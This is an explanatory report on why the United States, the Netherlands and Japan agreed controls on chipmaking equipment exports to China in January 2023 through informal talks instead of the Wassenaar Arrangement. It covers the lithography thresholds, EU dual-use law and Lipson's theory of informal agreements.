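# Why allied chip export controls were agreed through informal bilateral channels rather than standing forums

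## What was agreed, by whom and in what form

Export controls are rules that require companies to get a government's permission, called an export licence, before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The exporter tells officials what the item is, who will receive it and what it is for, and the officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Most goods need no licence, and governments chiefly require one for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both military and civilian uses.

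Since 2018 the United States has used export controls to keep China from making the most advanced computer chips. Many of those controls cover chipmaking equipment. American companies do not build all of this equipment, so the US government needed other governments to restrict their own companies too. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to do so in January 2023, in an understanding that has no published text and no known committee to oversee it. The three countries settled the matter in private talks even though they all belonged to the 42-member Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, and had worked through a tighter body, CoCom, against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

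### Why a handful of companies matter so much

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. Deposition tools add a thin film of material. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching tools then cut the pattern into the film, and inspection tools look for faults. The factory repeats this cycle many times. If a supplier stops selling the tools for one step, the factory cannot skip that step.

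Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in deposition, etching and inspection. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and Nikon of Japan make the next best kind, immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet). Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, is strong in the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), a paper by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen and Benson judged China's best lithography company to be more than fifteen years behind.

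### The US rules of 7 October 2022

Washington moved first and alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced new rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips, and also of the means to make such chips there. For equipment, what counts is the output of the factory that will use it. BIS treats a factory as advanced if it makes any of the following:

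- logic chips, the kind that do the computing, at the 16-nanometre generation or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below
- NAND, its storage memory, with 128 layers or more

An American company now needs a licence to sell any customer in China one of the eleven types of machine that are useful only for advanced production. The machines on a much longer list can make old chips as well as new ones, and they need a licence only when the buyer's factory is over one of the thresholds. Allen and Benson explain that the 14-nanometre factories of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, lost access to American equipment of either type, while its 28-nanometre factories could go on buying the general-purpose machines. US citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are wholly foreign.

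The presumption of denial turned these requirements into something close to a ban. Under this licensing policy, officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. If Applied Materials asks to sell a deposition tool to SMIC's 14-nanometre factory, for example, they refuse by default. The full text of the rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), makes an exception for factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries. BIS weighs those applications case by case, and soon after October it gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their Chinese plants.

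BIS had "briefed and consulted" close allies beforehand but did not wait for them. Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, and BIS cited urgency when it decided against a procedure that would have included public comment before the equipment rules took effect. Allen and Benson add that American officials acted first partly to show allies that they would not ask anyone to bear a cost the United States had refused to bear.

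### What Washington wanted from its allies

Acting alone left the United States open to backfilling, in which one country's firms sell a restricted buyer the goods that another country's firms may no longer supply. Tokyo Electron, for example, might sell a Chinese factory an etching machine that Lam may not. Before October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to compete in the product lines that Americans dominated, because the research would have cost billions for a small share of the market. With the Americans shut out of China, the same research might be profitable. Allen and Benson reckoned that China would need decades to replace the lost American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Their estimate is a judgement with no published model behind it, but it fits what US officials were saying about controls that other countries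 did not join.

The United States therefore wanted the Netherlands and Japan to promise not to backfill and not to sell China their own advanced lithography machines. People with knowledge of the January 2023 understanding told CSIS that it contained both promises. Its exact scope was guesswork at the time. Allen and Benson inferred from the October thresholds and from Dutch law that it probably covered EUV and immersion DUV but not older lithography.

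A stop on new machines does not affect those already installed, which still need servicing (maintenance, repair and updates at the customer's factory). Servicing has since become a separate dispute. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the MATCH Act, a US bill of 2026, would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China, and puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

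### How US rules reach foreign goods

Washington could use legal power as well as persuasion, because US law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims control over goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 it widened the rule to cover chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A factory in Taiwan that used American machines then needed US permission to fill a Huawei order.

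Under the de minimis rule, BIS claims control over a foreign product if controlled US-origin content exceeds a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few countries under the tightest restrictions. On this rule alone, a Dutch machine shipped to China would need to comply with US rules if such content made up 30 per cent of its value, but not if it made up 20 per cent.

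For some chipmaking equipment, the permitted share of American content is zero. Under the current regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the zero threshold for one class of equipment bound for advanced production does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. An ally can therefore remove that American claim of jurisdiction by controlling the item itself, which makes it hard to distinguish agreement from pressure.

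### Four properties that "informal bilateral" runs together

Calling the resulting arrangement informal and bilateral, as is common, leaves at least four questions open: whether it is legally binding, whether its content is public, whether it has two parties or several, and whether it was made once or is maintained by a body that meets regularly. The answers can combine in almost any way, as the two older bodies show. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), by Christopher Casey, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, describes both.

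| | Legally binding? | Public? | Parties | One-off or standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | No; an informal organisation | No; largely hidden from view | Several: most NATO members, Japan, Australia | Standing, until 1994 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No; members apply its lists voluntarily | Yes | 42, Russia among them | Standing, since 1996 |
| January 2023 understanding | No, as far as outsiders know | No | Three: United States, Netherlands, Japan | One-off, with details left for later talks |

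The 2023 understanding differs from CoCom in having no committee, as the last column shows. It was bilateral in how Washington dealt with its partners, but not in its outcome. None of the three arrangements is a binding treaty, and CoCom's members also wanted secrecy and got it. Secrecy alone, or the difficulty of making treaties alone, therefore explains part of the choice but not the lack of a committee.

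Casey distinguishes between institutions open to almost any state, such as Wassenaar, restricted institutions, such as CoCom, and ad hoc coordination among a few like-minded governments. The chip controls belong in the ad hoc group.

### How a promise without legal force can bind

ASML is not a party to the January 2023 understanding, but it must comply with Dutch export law. In June 2023 the Dutch government issued a regulation requiring licences for chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled. The same year, Japan imposed licence requirements on 23 types of equipment under its 1949 foreign trade act. Both steps appear in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). An exporter that ships controlled equipment without a required licence commits an offence at home, whether or not the understanding between the governments was legally binding.

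A government can sometimes restrict exports without a new rule. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export one. Wassenaar lets each member decide whether to grant a licence, and in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting them for EUV machines bound for China. Allen and Benson point out that a government might never publish a change of this sort, such as a move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

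However, national law binds the company without committing the government to maintain the restrictions. A later Dutch cabinet could amend the regulation or start approving applications, and no court could hold it to what its predecessor told the Americans. Scholars of international relations have long asked how much weight such a promise can carry.

### Lipson's account of informal agreements

The standard treatment of informal agreements is *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), by Charles Lipson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Lipson argues that treaties use the language of obligation but cannot bind states as a contract binds parties under domestic law, because no authority stands above states to enforce them. Breaking a treaty does, however, damage a government's reputation more than breaking an informal agreement, because the government gave its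 word solemnly and in public. An informal agreement may be an exchange of letters, an oral bargain or a joint communiqué, and may be made by a head of state or by much more junior officials. States use such agreements even for important matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis through letters and secret oral assurances.

Lipson gives four reasons why states choose informal agreements. Each might explain the chip controls and has a testable implication.

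Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, and in this case the audience they had in mind was probably Beijing. Allen and Benson thought all three governments kept quiet in the hope of making China less likely to retaliate. If so, secrecy should have given them some protection, or at least the people who insisted on it should have had reason to expect it would.

The governments may have avoided a treaty because they did not want to seek ratification, but that would not explain why they did not use a non-binding committee, which they could have joined without ratifying anything. A treaty would have gone to legislatures, and the Dutch coalition of early 2023 had only a thin majority. Existing law let the Dutch cabinet impose licence requirements without a vote.

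Lipson also argues that states choose informal agreements when they want to revise terms easily, and he ties this to uncertainty. Nuclear arms agreements usually took treaty form because weapons programmes move slowly and each side could forecast what it would give up under a limit over the life of the deal. OPEC members keep their quotas informal because the oil market keeps changing. Chip technology looks more like the oil market, since the United States rewrote its own equipment rules in 2023 and again in 2024. One would therefore expect the allies to have revised their controls alongside it with little friction.

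The last reason is speed. The three governments reached their understanding less than four months after the October rules, which is quick for an agreement among three countries, although the Dutch had already conceded on EUV in 2019.

The fuller text by Lipson, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007), describes the drawbacks of informal agreements. They are easy to abandon as well as to amend. Hidden agreements also bind successor governments poorly, give third parties no information, and may confuse people inside the governments that made them. In Lipson's example, West European governments agreed to help with the embargo on the Soviet bloc but demanded secrecy because the embargo was unpopular at home. The allies were cooperating, but Congress did not believe the State Department's assurances of this, and in 1951 it passed a law to cut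 off aid to any ally that did not cooperate.

Lipson explains why states avoid treaties, but he says much less about why they would avoid a committee. He also writes mainly about bargains in which each side makes concessions expecting the other to do the same, but the Netherlands and Japan were dealing with the United States, which could extend its own law to their exporters. A government in that position may keep an agreement informal to avoid showing how little choice it had.

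### Timeline, 2018 to December 2026

- August 2018: The United States enacts the Export Control Reform Act, the permanent legal basis for its dual-use controls.
- 2019: The Dutch government stops granting licences for EUV machines to China.
- 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei.
- 2021: A US national commission on AI urges the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion DUV.
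- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- Late January 2023: The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach their understanding.
- 2023: Japan places licence requirements on 23 types of chipmaking equipment.
- June 2023: The Netherlands issues its regulation on chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS revises its equipment rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
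- December 2024: BIS controls more equipment and widens its reach over foreign-made machines in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- September 2025: BIS withdraws, with effect from 31 December, the standing authorisation that let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China, the Congressional Research Service reports.
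- 2026: Members of the US Congress propose the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).
- Mid-November 2026: The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.
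- 25 November 2026: The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, says in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions.
- 30 November 2026: The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voices serious concerns about the bill.
- Early December 2026: The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calls the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

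## Why the existing forums could not deliver the controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use goods covered EUV lithography but not immersion DUV, and Russia could block any attempt to add it. The arrangement otherwise seemed well suited to an allied rule on chipmaking equipment. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan were all members, it had a secretariat in Vienna, and its list already had a section on machines for making semiconductors.

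### How members change the list

The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996, as amended in 2001) requires consensus for every decision, so a single member can block an addition to the control list, a deletion from it or the admission of a new state. William Reinsch, a former US Commerce Department official, explains in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that members make decisions at only one meeting a year and that proposals need long preparation. The list in force at the time of the January 2023 understanding was dated 1 December 2022, less than two months after the US rules of October. If Washington had proposed those rules at Wassenaar, it would probably have waited until December 2023 for a decision, even if nobody objected.

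Russia was very likely to object. Allen and Benson of CSIS reported in early 2023 that Moscow had made clear it would veto any proposed reform of the list. The other members could not remove Russia to avoid a veto, because the Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Reinsch thought several members would oppose an expulsion in any case, and the result would be "Wassenaar minus three or four rather than minus one".

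Russia has not blocked every change to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated them again that year. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, small updates went through, but Russia vetoed several additions, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, then controlled those items on their own. Consensus had also been hard to reach before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The chair of each plenary is supposed to negotiate a public statement that all members accept. Britain, which held the chair in 2018, instead issued its own, *Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Meeting, 5-6 December 2018* (2018), and apparently regretted the lack of a common one.

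### Why the list missed immersion DUV

Immersion DUV escaped the list because of a formula. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022), members control an ordinary lithography machine if it meets either of two tests. One is a light source with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. The other is the ability to print a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nanometres or less, which the exporter calculates as follows:

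minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can take in, and a wider cone gives a finer pattern. K accounts for the rest of the printing process, and Wassenaar's members fixed it at 0.35.

EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so they easily meet the wavelength test. The more advanced DUV machines, both immersion and "dry", use light of exactly 193 nanometres. The test requires a wavelength shorter than that, so these machines can be controlled only under the formula. Immersion machines have water between the lens and the wafer, which raises their numerical aperture to about 1.35, compared with about 0.93 for the best dry machines. For immersion machines, the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, which is over the limit.

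| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature size with K = 0.35 | Feature size with K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |

The entry left out immersion DUV machines as a class, and a better lens would not have changed this. With K at 0.35, a 193-nanometre machine needs a numerical aperture of 1.5 to reach 45 nanometres, but the optical properties of water limit any lens working through it to less than about 1.44.

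Real immersion machines print finer patterns than the formula implies. In *Litho World & Commerce*, an engineer writing as Lithos Graphien puts the lowest usable K for these machines at 0.27 and their real limit at 38 nanometres. Graphien explains that engineers start from the pattern they want and work out K from it, so a K fixed in advance does not describe any machine's true resolution. Graphien blames the US Commerce Department for choosing 0.35 in October 2022, but a correction to the EU's list had used the same constant that January (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

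The formula also ignores multiple patterning, in which a factory builds one layer of a chip from two or more exposures. Allen and Benson accepted that older machines could in theory print finer patterns this way, but doubted that a factory relying on them alone could make advanced chips at a competitive cost and quality. Later in 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose main chip came from a Chinese 7-nanometre process. Graphien points out that the first 7-nanometre chips had been made on immersion machines, with three or four passes for the most critical layers. So the machines that Wassenaar's members had left uncontrolled could make chips that the United States wanted to keep China from making.

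In October 2023, BIS changed K to 0.25 in the US version of the entry (BIS 2023). This lowered the calculated feature size of an immersion machine from 50 to 36 nanometres, well under the limit, while dry machines, at 52 nanometres, stayed above it. On this test alone, the United States would have controlled every 193-nanometre machine with a numerical aperture above about 1.07, including immersion models that factories use for older chips.

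BIS therefore added a second condition, "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed on the same wafer. This matters most in multiple patterning, where several exposures have to fit together. An immersion machine needs a licence under this entry only if its overlay error is 2.4 nanometres or less. Graphien worried that the new K might ban all immersion machines, but the entry covers only machines that meet both conditions.

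The Dutch government had made the same change to K four months earlier, in a regulation it published in the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2023), but with a tighter overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres. According to Graphien, one ASML model, the 1980Di, fell between the two limits, so the American rule covered it but the Dutch rule did not. An undated Latvian government file contains a lithography entry with Wassenaar's numbering and the Dutch limit, which suggests that officials had at least drafted a similar change for the common list. Changing the constant in Wassenaar would have required the consent of 42 governments, whereas the Netherlands and the United States each changed it alone.

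### The missing entries for etching and deposition

Wassenaar's members had kept an entry for lithography but dropped those for etching and deposition machines, which the 2022 list marks as unused since 2015 and 2011 respectively. BIS explains that members dropped etching machines because countries outside the arrangement could supply them, and deposition machines because of foreign supply and technical progress. This made sense for ordinary tools, since a control does little good if the buyer can go elsewhere.

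BIS argued in 2023 that the newest etching machines, which remove material with atomic precision, come only from Wassenaar members. It added them to the US list, along with sixteen types of deposition equipment and several kinds of annealing and cleaning machines. An equally broad Wassenaar proposal would have required rewriting most of the section on chipmaking equipment, and members could have objected to every line.

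### What a listing could have achieved

Even if Russia had agreed to all of it, Wassenaar's purpose would still have fitted the American aim badly. Its founders wanted to prevent "destabilizing accumulations" of weapons and the dual-use goods behind them, and they agreed that the arrangement would not be directed against any state or group of states or impede genuine civil trade. The US controls mainly targeted China, and they could also affect civil trade, because a factory that can make a processor for a military supercomputer can also make one for a phone. American officials answered the concern about civil trade by tying the controls to China's nuclear weapons work and military modernisation, but in Vienna they would have had to make their case without naming any country.

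Members were evidently able to fit advanced chips within the mandate when they all agreed. The 2022 list already included blank masks for EUV lithography, software for preparing EUV patterns and software for designing the newest type of transistor, none of which is close to a weapon.

The form of the list was a harder obstacle to overcome. Wassenaar's members describe goods by technical properties, whereas the October 2022 rules depend partly on who is buying. If SMIC's 28-nanometre and 14-nanometre factories order the same machine, no technical threshold can block one sale and allow the other.

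Members also promise only to require a licence for listed goods, and each decides alone whether to grant it. If one refuses, the others can still approve the same sale. A government that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of another member's refusal must tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, by which time the machine may already be in China. CoCom had been stricter, because its members could veto one another's exports.

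CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* illustrates the effects of this freedom with Project 909, which China launched in the 1990s to build up its own chip industry. Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold China sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing US companies' applications. The paper also criticizes Wassenaar because members cannot force one another to comply and because Taiwan, Singapore and Israel do not belong to it. Their absence matters a good deal for controls on chips but less for controls on chipmaking equipment, because the countries that lead in the most important machines are all members.

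EUV machines are the clearest example of the limits of listing. They were on the control list, but the United States still had to persuade the Dutch government in direct talks to refuse the export licences.

### Why The Hague could move before Brussels

The European Union also had a control list. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) binds every member state directly, but it mostly reproduces what Wassenaar and the similar bodies for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology have agreed. In 2022 the EU's lithography entry had the same 45-nanometre limit and the same K as Wassenaar's, so it also did not cover immersion DUV.

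EU sanctions, such as those against Russia, need the unanimous consent of all member states. Allen and Benson write that EU export controls do too, but the Commission updates the dual-use list by its own regulation. Its power to do so is tied mainly to commitments that governments have made in bodies such as Wassenaar. Brussels had difficulty in early 2023 because there was no new commitment to copy.

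National governments had more room. The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, lets them control goods that are not on the common list in several situations:

- Under Article 4, exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities tell them that it may serve a purpose such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the missiles that carry them.
- Under Article 9, a member state may require licences for unlisted items, or ban their export, on grounds of public security or human rights. It can do this by publishing a national list.
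- Under Article 10, the authorities of another member state can use that published list to require a licence for the same items, if they inform the exporter that the goods may be put to a use of concern.

Governments use these powers. Bulgaria, for example, requires a licence for unlisted items when the conditions of Article 4, 5, 9 or 10 are met, according to a notice of national measures in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

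Early in 2023 Allen and Benson expected the Dutch to rely on Article 4. They thought American officials had stressed the link between advanced chips and nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch government that it had this power. But a government that relies on Article 4 has to connect particular exports to a suspected use in weapons. Article 9 suits a general list of machines better, because public security is a broader ground and the licence requirement applies before anyone knows who the customer is. That June the Netherlands issued a regulation in the form of such a list.

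The Netherlands could therefore act faster than the Commission. A Dutch minister could sign a regulation and publish it in the gazette without a parliamentary vote or another government's consent. The Commission would first have needed a text that member states had accepted elsewhere. Its updates must then wait while the European Parliament and the member states' governments have a chance to object. The Commission signed the 2025 list on 8 September, for example, and published it on 14 November.

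The drawback of acting alone was that the Dutch licence requirement covers exports from the Netherlands, and a German or Belgian exporter of the same item comes under it only if the authorities there use Article 10. The risk of uncontrolled exports was small for complete lithography machines, because the EU had a single large supplier, but larger for components, many of which come from Germany.

The EU list has since added some of the items that Russia blocked at Wassenaar. On 20 November 2025, six days after the Commission published its new list, the Netherlands withdrew one set of national controls and amended its regulation on chipmaking equipment to account for it. Under the new annex, the Staatscourant's *Bijlage behorende bij de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), the national entry applies to equipment, software and technology that the corresponding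 EU entries do not cover. The Netherlands therefore still needed a national list to fill gaps in the EU one more than two years after it had acted alone.

### Chip 4 and the Trade and Technology Council

Two newer forums excluded Russia, but neither produced controls on chipmaking equipment. One was Chip 4, the name given to talks that the United States proposed in 2022 with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The talks officially covered the security of chip supply, including early warning of shortages. South Korea took part reluctantly because China was the largest market for its chips, Samsung and SK Hynix had big factories there, and officials in Seoul did not want to be seen joining a bloc against Beijing. Participants kept to supply chains and agreed no export restrictions. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, was not part of the group, so Chip 4 could not have settled whether to restrict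 exports of ASML's machines even if its members had been willing.

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which dates from 2021, included the Netherlands through the EU, but not Japan. Officials used its export control working group to exchange information about risks and licensing practice, and to consult on the restrictions against Russia, but they did not agree controls on chipmaking equipment for China there. The European Commission led the EU side, but national authorities decide on export licences, so American officials who wanted ASML's applications refused had to talk to the Dutch government.

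### What Russia's veto leaves unexplained

Russia's veto explains why several additions to the Wassenaar list have failed since the invasion of Ukraine, and why the allies could not count on adding immersion DUV. It does not explain why they first chose an informal channel, because the Dutch decision on EUV came three years before the invasion and needed no change to the list. The United States wanted licences refused, and Wassenaar leaves that decision to each government even when all 42 members agree on the goods. A working Wassenaar would have saved the allies some drafting and given them a common threshold for immersion DUV, but they would still have needed the private talks.

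Russia's veto has also turned out to be less of a barrier than it seemed in early 2023. Governments can discuss a new entry in Vienna and, if Russia blocks it, adopt the text at home. SIPRI reports that a growing number have done so. American officials also still saw a role for Wassenaar. In its October 2023 rule, BIS described the new equipment controls as urgent measures "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement" and said it expected formal multilateral controls to follow.

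The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could have avoided Russia's veto in Wassenaar by setting up a committee of three. Reinsch thought that a small body limited to the producers of one technology would be easier to create and run than a reformed Wassenaar, and CoCom had already worked in secret and without a treaty. The small number of suppliers made a committee less necessary, since three governments can settle a good deal by telephone, but it also made one easier to set up. However, the committee's membership would have been known and its target obvious, and the Dutch and Japanese governments had to consider how China might respond.

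## The January 2023 understanding and how it became law

American officials had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict more of their chipmaking equipment well before October 2022, the New York Times reported (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*). The US rules issued that month made the request more urgent. Their new foreign direct product provisions covered certain foreign-made chips but not chipmaking machines. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said soon afterwards that nothing had changed for lithography equipment leaving the Netherlands (Madhani and Corder, 2023, *Biden hosts Netherlands prime minister for talks on semiconductors, Ukraine*). ASML could still sell immersion DUV machines to Chinese factories that had just lost their American suppliers.

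### Separate talks with The Hague and Tokyo

The Dutch cabinet already had its own framework for judging exports of chip technology, which it had adopted on 18 December 2020 and shared with parliament in confidence the same day. Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister, described it in the *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), a letter to parliament of 1 December 2022. Officials were to weigh each licence application against three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The last two aims go well beyond military use, so the cabinet had grounds to refuse some sales regardless of what the United States wanted.

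MPs had also asked what other governments wanted from the Netherlands. Schreinemacher declined to answer in public because the talks were confidential. She attached an annex that only MPs could read, and they had closed briefings scheduled for 1 and 8 December. She confirmed that the Netherlands was holding bilateral talks on export controls with the United States, Japan, South Korea and other like-minded countries. She wrote that the October rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff, and that Dutch officials were talking to the US government about the unintended effects on competition.

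In January 2023 President Biden pressed the two allied leaders in person, at separate meetings. He first met Fumio Kishida, the Japanese prime minister, and in a joint statement the two governments promised in general terms to protect and promote "critical and emerging technologies". He met Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, on 17 January. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Mark Rutte* (2023) mentions "secure supply chains and critical technologies" but not export controls. Yet the president's press secretary told reporters the same day that the chip restrictions "did come up", according to the International Business Times (2023).

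Rutte reported only "gradual progress" after the visit. *Dutch Dilemma*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, interpreted this as diplomatic language for disagreement and said the Dutch resented what they saw as American bullying. The National (2023), however, reported that the Dutch side denied being "put under pressure" in the talks. The governments reached an agreement ten days after the visit. Either they settled a real disagreement very quickly or Rutte had been saying as little as he could, and his later remarks make the second explanation at least plausible.

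### The meeting of 27 January

The process was mostly bilateral, but its last step was trilateral. Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington together for talks led by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, which ended on Friday 27 January. The Dutch and Japanese also talked to each other directly. Schreinemacher had listed Japan among the countries the Dutch were talking to, and the Japanese trade minister later said that he had exchanged views with the Netherlands himself.

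There was a good commercial reason to conclude the talks in a joint meeting. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and the Japanese, like the Americans, feared that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market. In immersion lithography, ASML and Nikon were each other's only competitors, so if the Netherlands had restricted ASML while Japan left Nikon alone, Nikon could have picked up the orders. American officials could have carried assurances between the two capitals, but a joint meeting let each government hear the other's promise directly.

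### No text and no announcement

The three governments published no text and held no signing ceremony. In The Hague that Friday, before the talks had ended, Rutte said that if something came of them, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible". Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) nevertheless reported the agreement the same day, citing people familiar with the matter. It also reported that no public announcement was planned, that the legal work might take months, and that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines, with similar limits for Nikon.

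Officials went on refusing to discuss what newspapers had already printed:

- On 27 January Biden said of the talks that "a lot of it is private". His national security spokesman, John Kirby, confirmed that the Dutch and Japanese had come to discuss emerging technologies and Ukraine, but would not say whether there was a deal.
- On 29 January ASML said that it knew no details of the agreement or of how it would affect the company, according to Durbin and Madhani (2023), in *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*.
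- On 31 January Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, said: "We can't talk about the deal right now." He suggested that reporters ask the Japanese and the Dutch. Alper and Shepardson (2023), who reported the remark for Reuters, called it the most direct American acknowledgement so far that a deal existed.
- On 14 February Yasutoshi Nishimura, the minister in charge of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), said that Japan had made no decision to tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. The remark is in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

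Nishimura published a draft list of 23 items less than seven weeks later, so his officials were very probably already working on it when he spoke. His statement may still have been narrowly correct, because Japan had not yet made any formal decision under its own law. He could answer this way because the agreement was unpublished.

The usual explanation for the silence is fear of Chinese retaliation. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, cites a person familiar with the matter who gave this explanation, and adds that, for similar reasons, both allies chose to draft their own measures instead of adopting the American ones. But the silence cannot have been meant to hide the talks from Beijing, because a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had publicly urged both countries to resist American pressure before Rutte reached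 the White House.

### How outsiders worked out the contents

Allen and Benson of CSIS called the Biden administration "remarkably leak-proof" on the subject, although the deal's existence and general direction had leaked to the press. The technical thresholds had not leaked, and companies needed those to know which machines they could still sell.

Sources had confirmed only two promises to CSIS, on advanced lithography and backfilling, so Allen and Benson had to infer the rest of the deal. They began with five kinds of lithography machine, from the most to the least advanced: EUV, immersion DUV, dry DUV, an older type of DUV that uses krypton fluoride lasers, and i-line, which factories already used widely in the mid-1980s. The deal almost certainly covered EUV, because the Dutch had been refusing those licences since 2019. Nobody needs i-line for advanced chips, so it was almost certainly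 left out. It was unclear where the governments had drawn the line among the three kinds of DUV.

Several clues suggested that the agreement would cover immersion machines. The October rules were meant to keep China's logic chips above the 16-nanometre generation, and the US national commission on AI had already recommended restricting EUV and immersion machines for that purpose. Export controls are less effective when the buyer can get the goods elsewhere, and China's own SMEE was marketing dry and krypton fluoride machines, though these were much worse than the Dutch and Japanese ones. Most Chinese factories made older chips, so controls starting at immersion would leave much of that trade unaffected, which might help to bring in other European governments later. Finally, the Dutch could already refuse licences for EUV, so an agreement covering only EUV would have added little.

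They were less sure about components, and called their suggestion that the deal might restrict consulting services "more speculative". They also expected both allies to follow the United States in treating factories in China differently depending on whether their owners were Chinese or foreign.

Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because the governments had yet to work out some of the details. Swanson reported that the negotiations would probably continue, and that they had already involved long technical discussions about which technologies to restrict and doubts about whether each government had the legal power to restrict them. ASML believed that the Dutch parliament would have to pass a new law. Allen and Benson thought that neither the Netherlands nor Japan would need one, and they were right, as each government used a ministerial order under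 existing law.

### The Dutch regulation

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023 in another letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She did not name a target country or any company. She wrote that the controls would cover very specific technologies in which the Netherlands had a leading position, including the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition. She called the selection "surgical". She said only that the Netherlands had held talks with "international partners" and that these too had shown the need for further national controls, and she did not mention the January meeting.

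She also promised to propose the same controls at Wassenaar, though she thought consensus was unlikely. She did not expect many other EU members to apply the Dutch list quickly. Few of them had companies that made such machines, and no government had yet used the EU provision for adopting another member's list.

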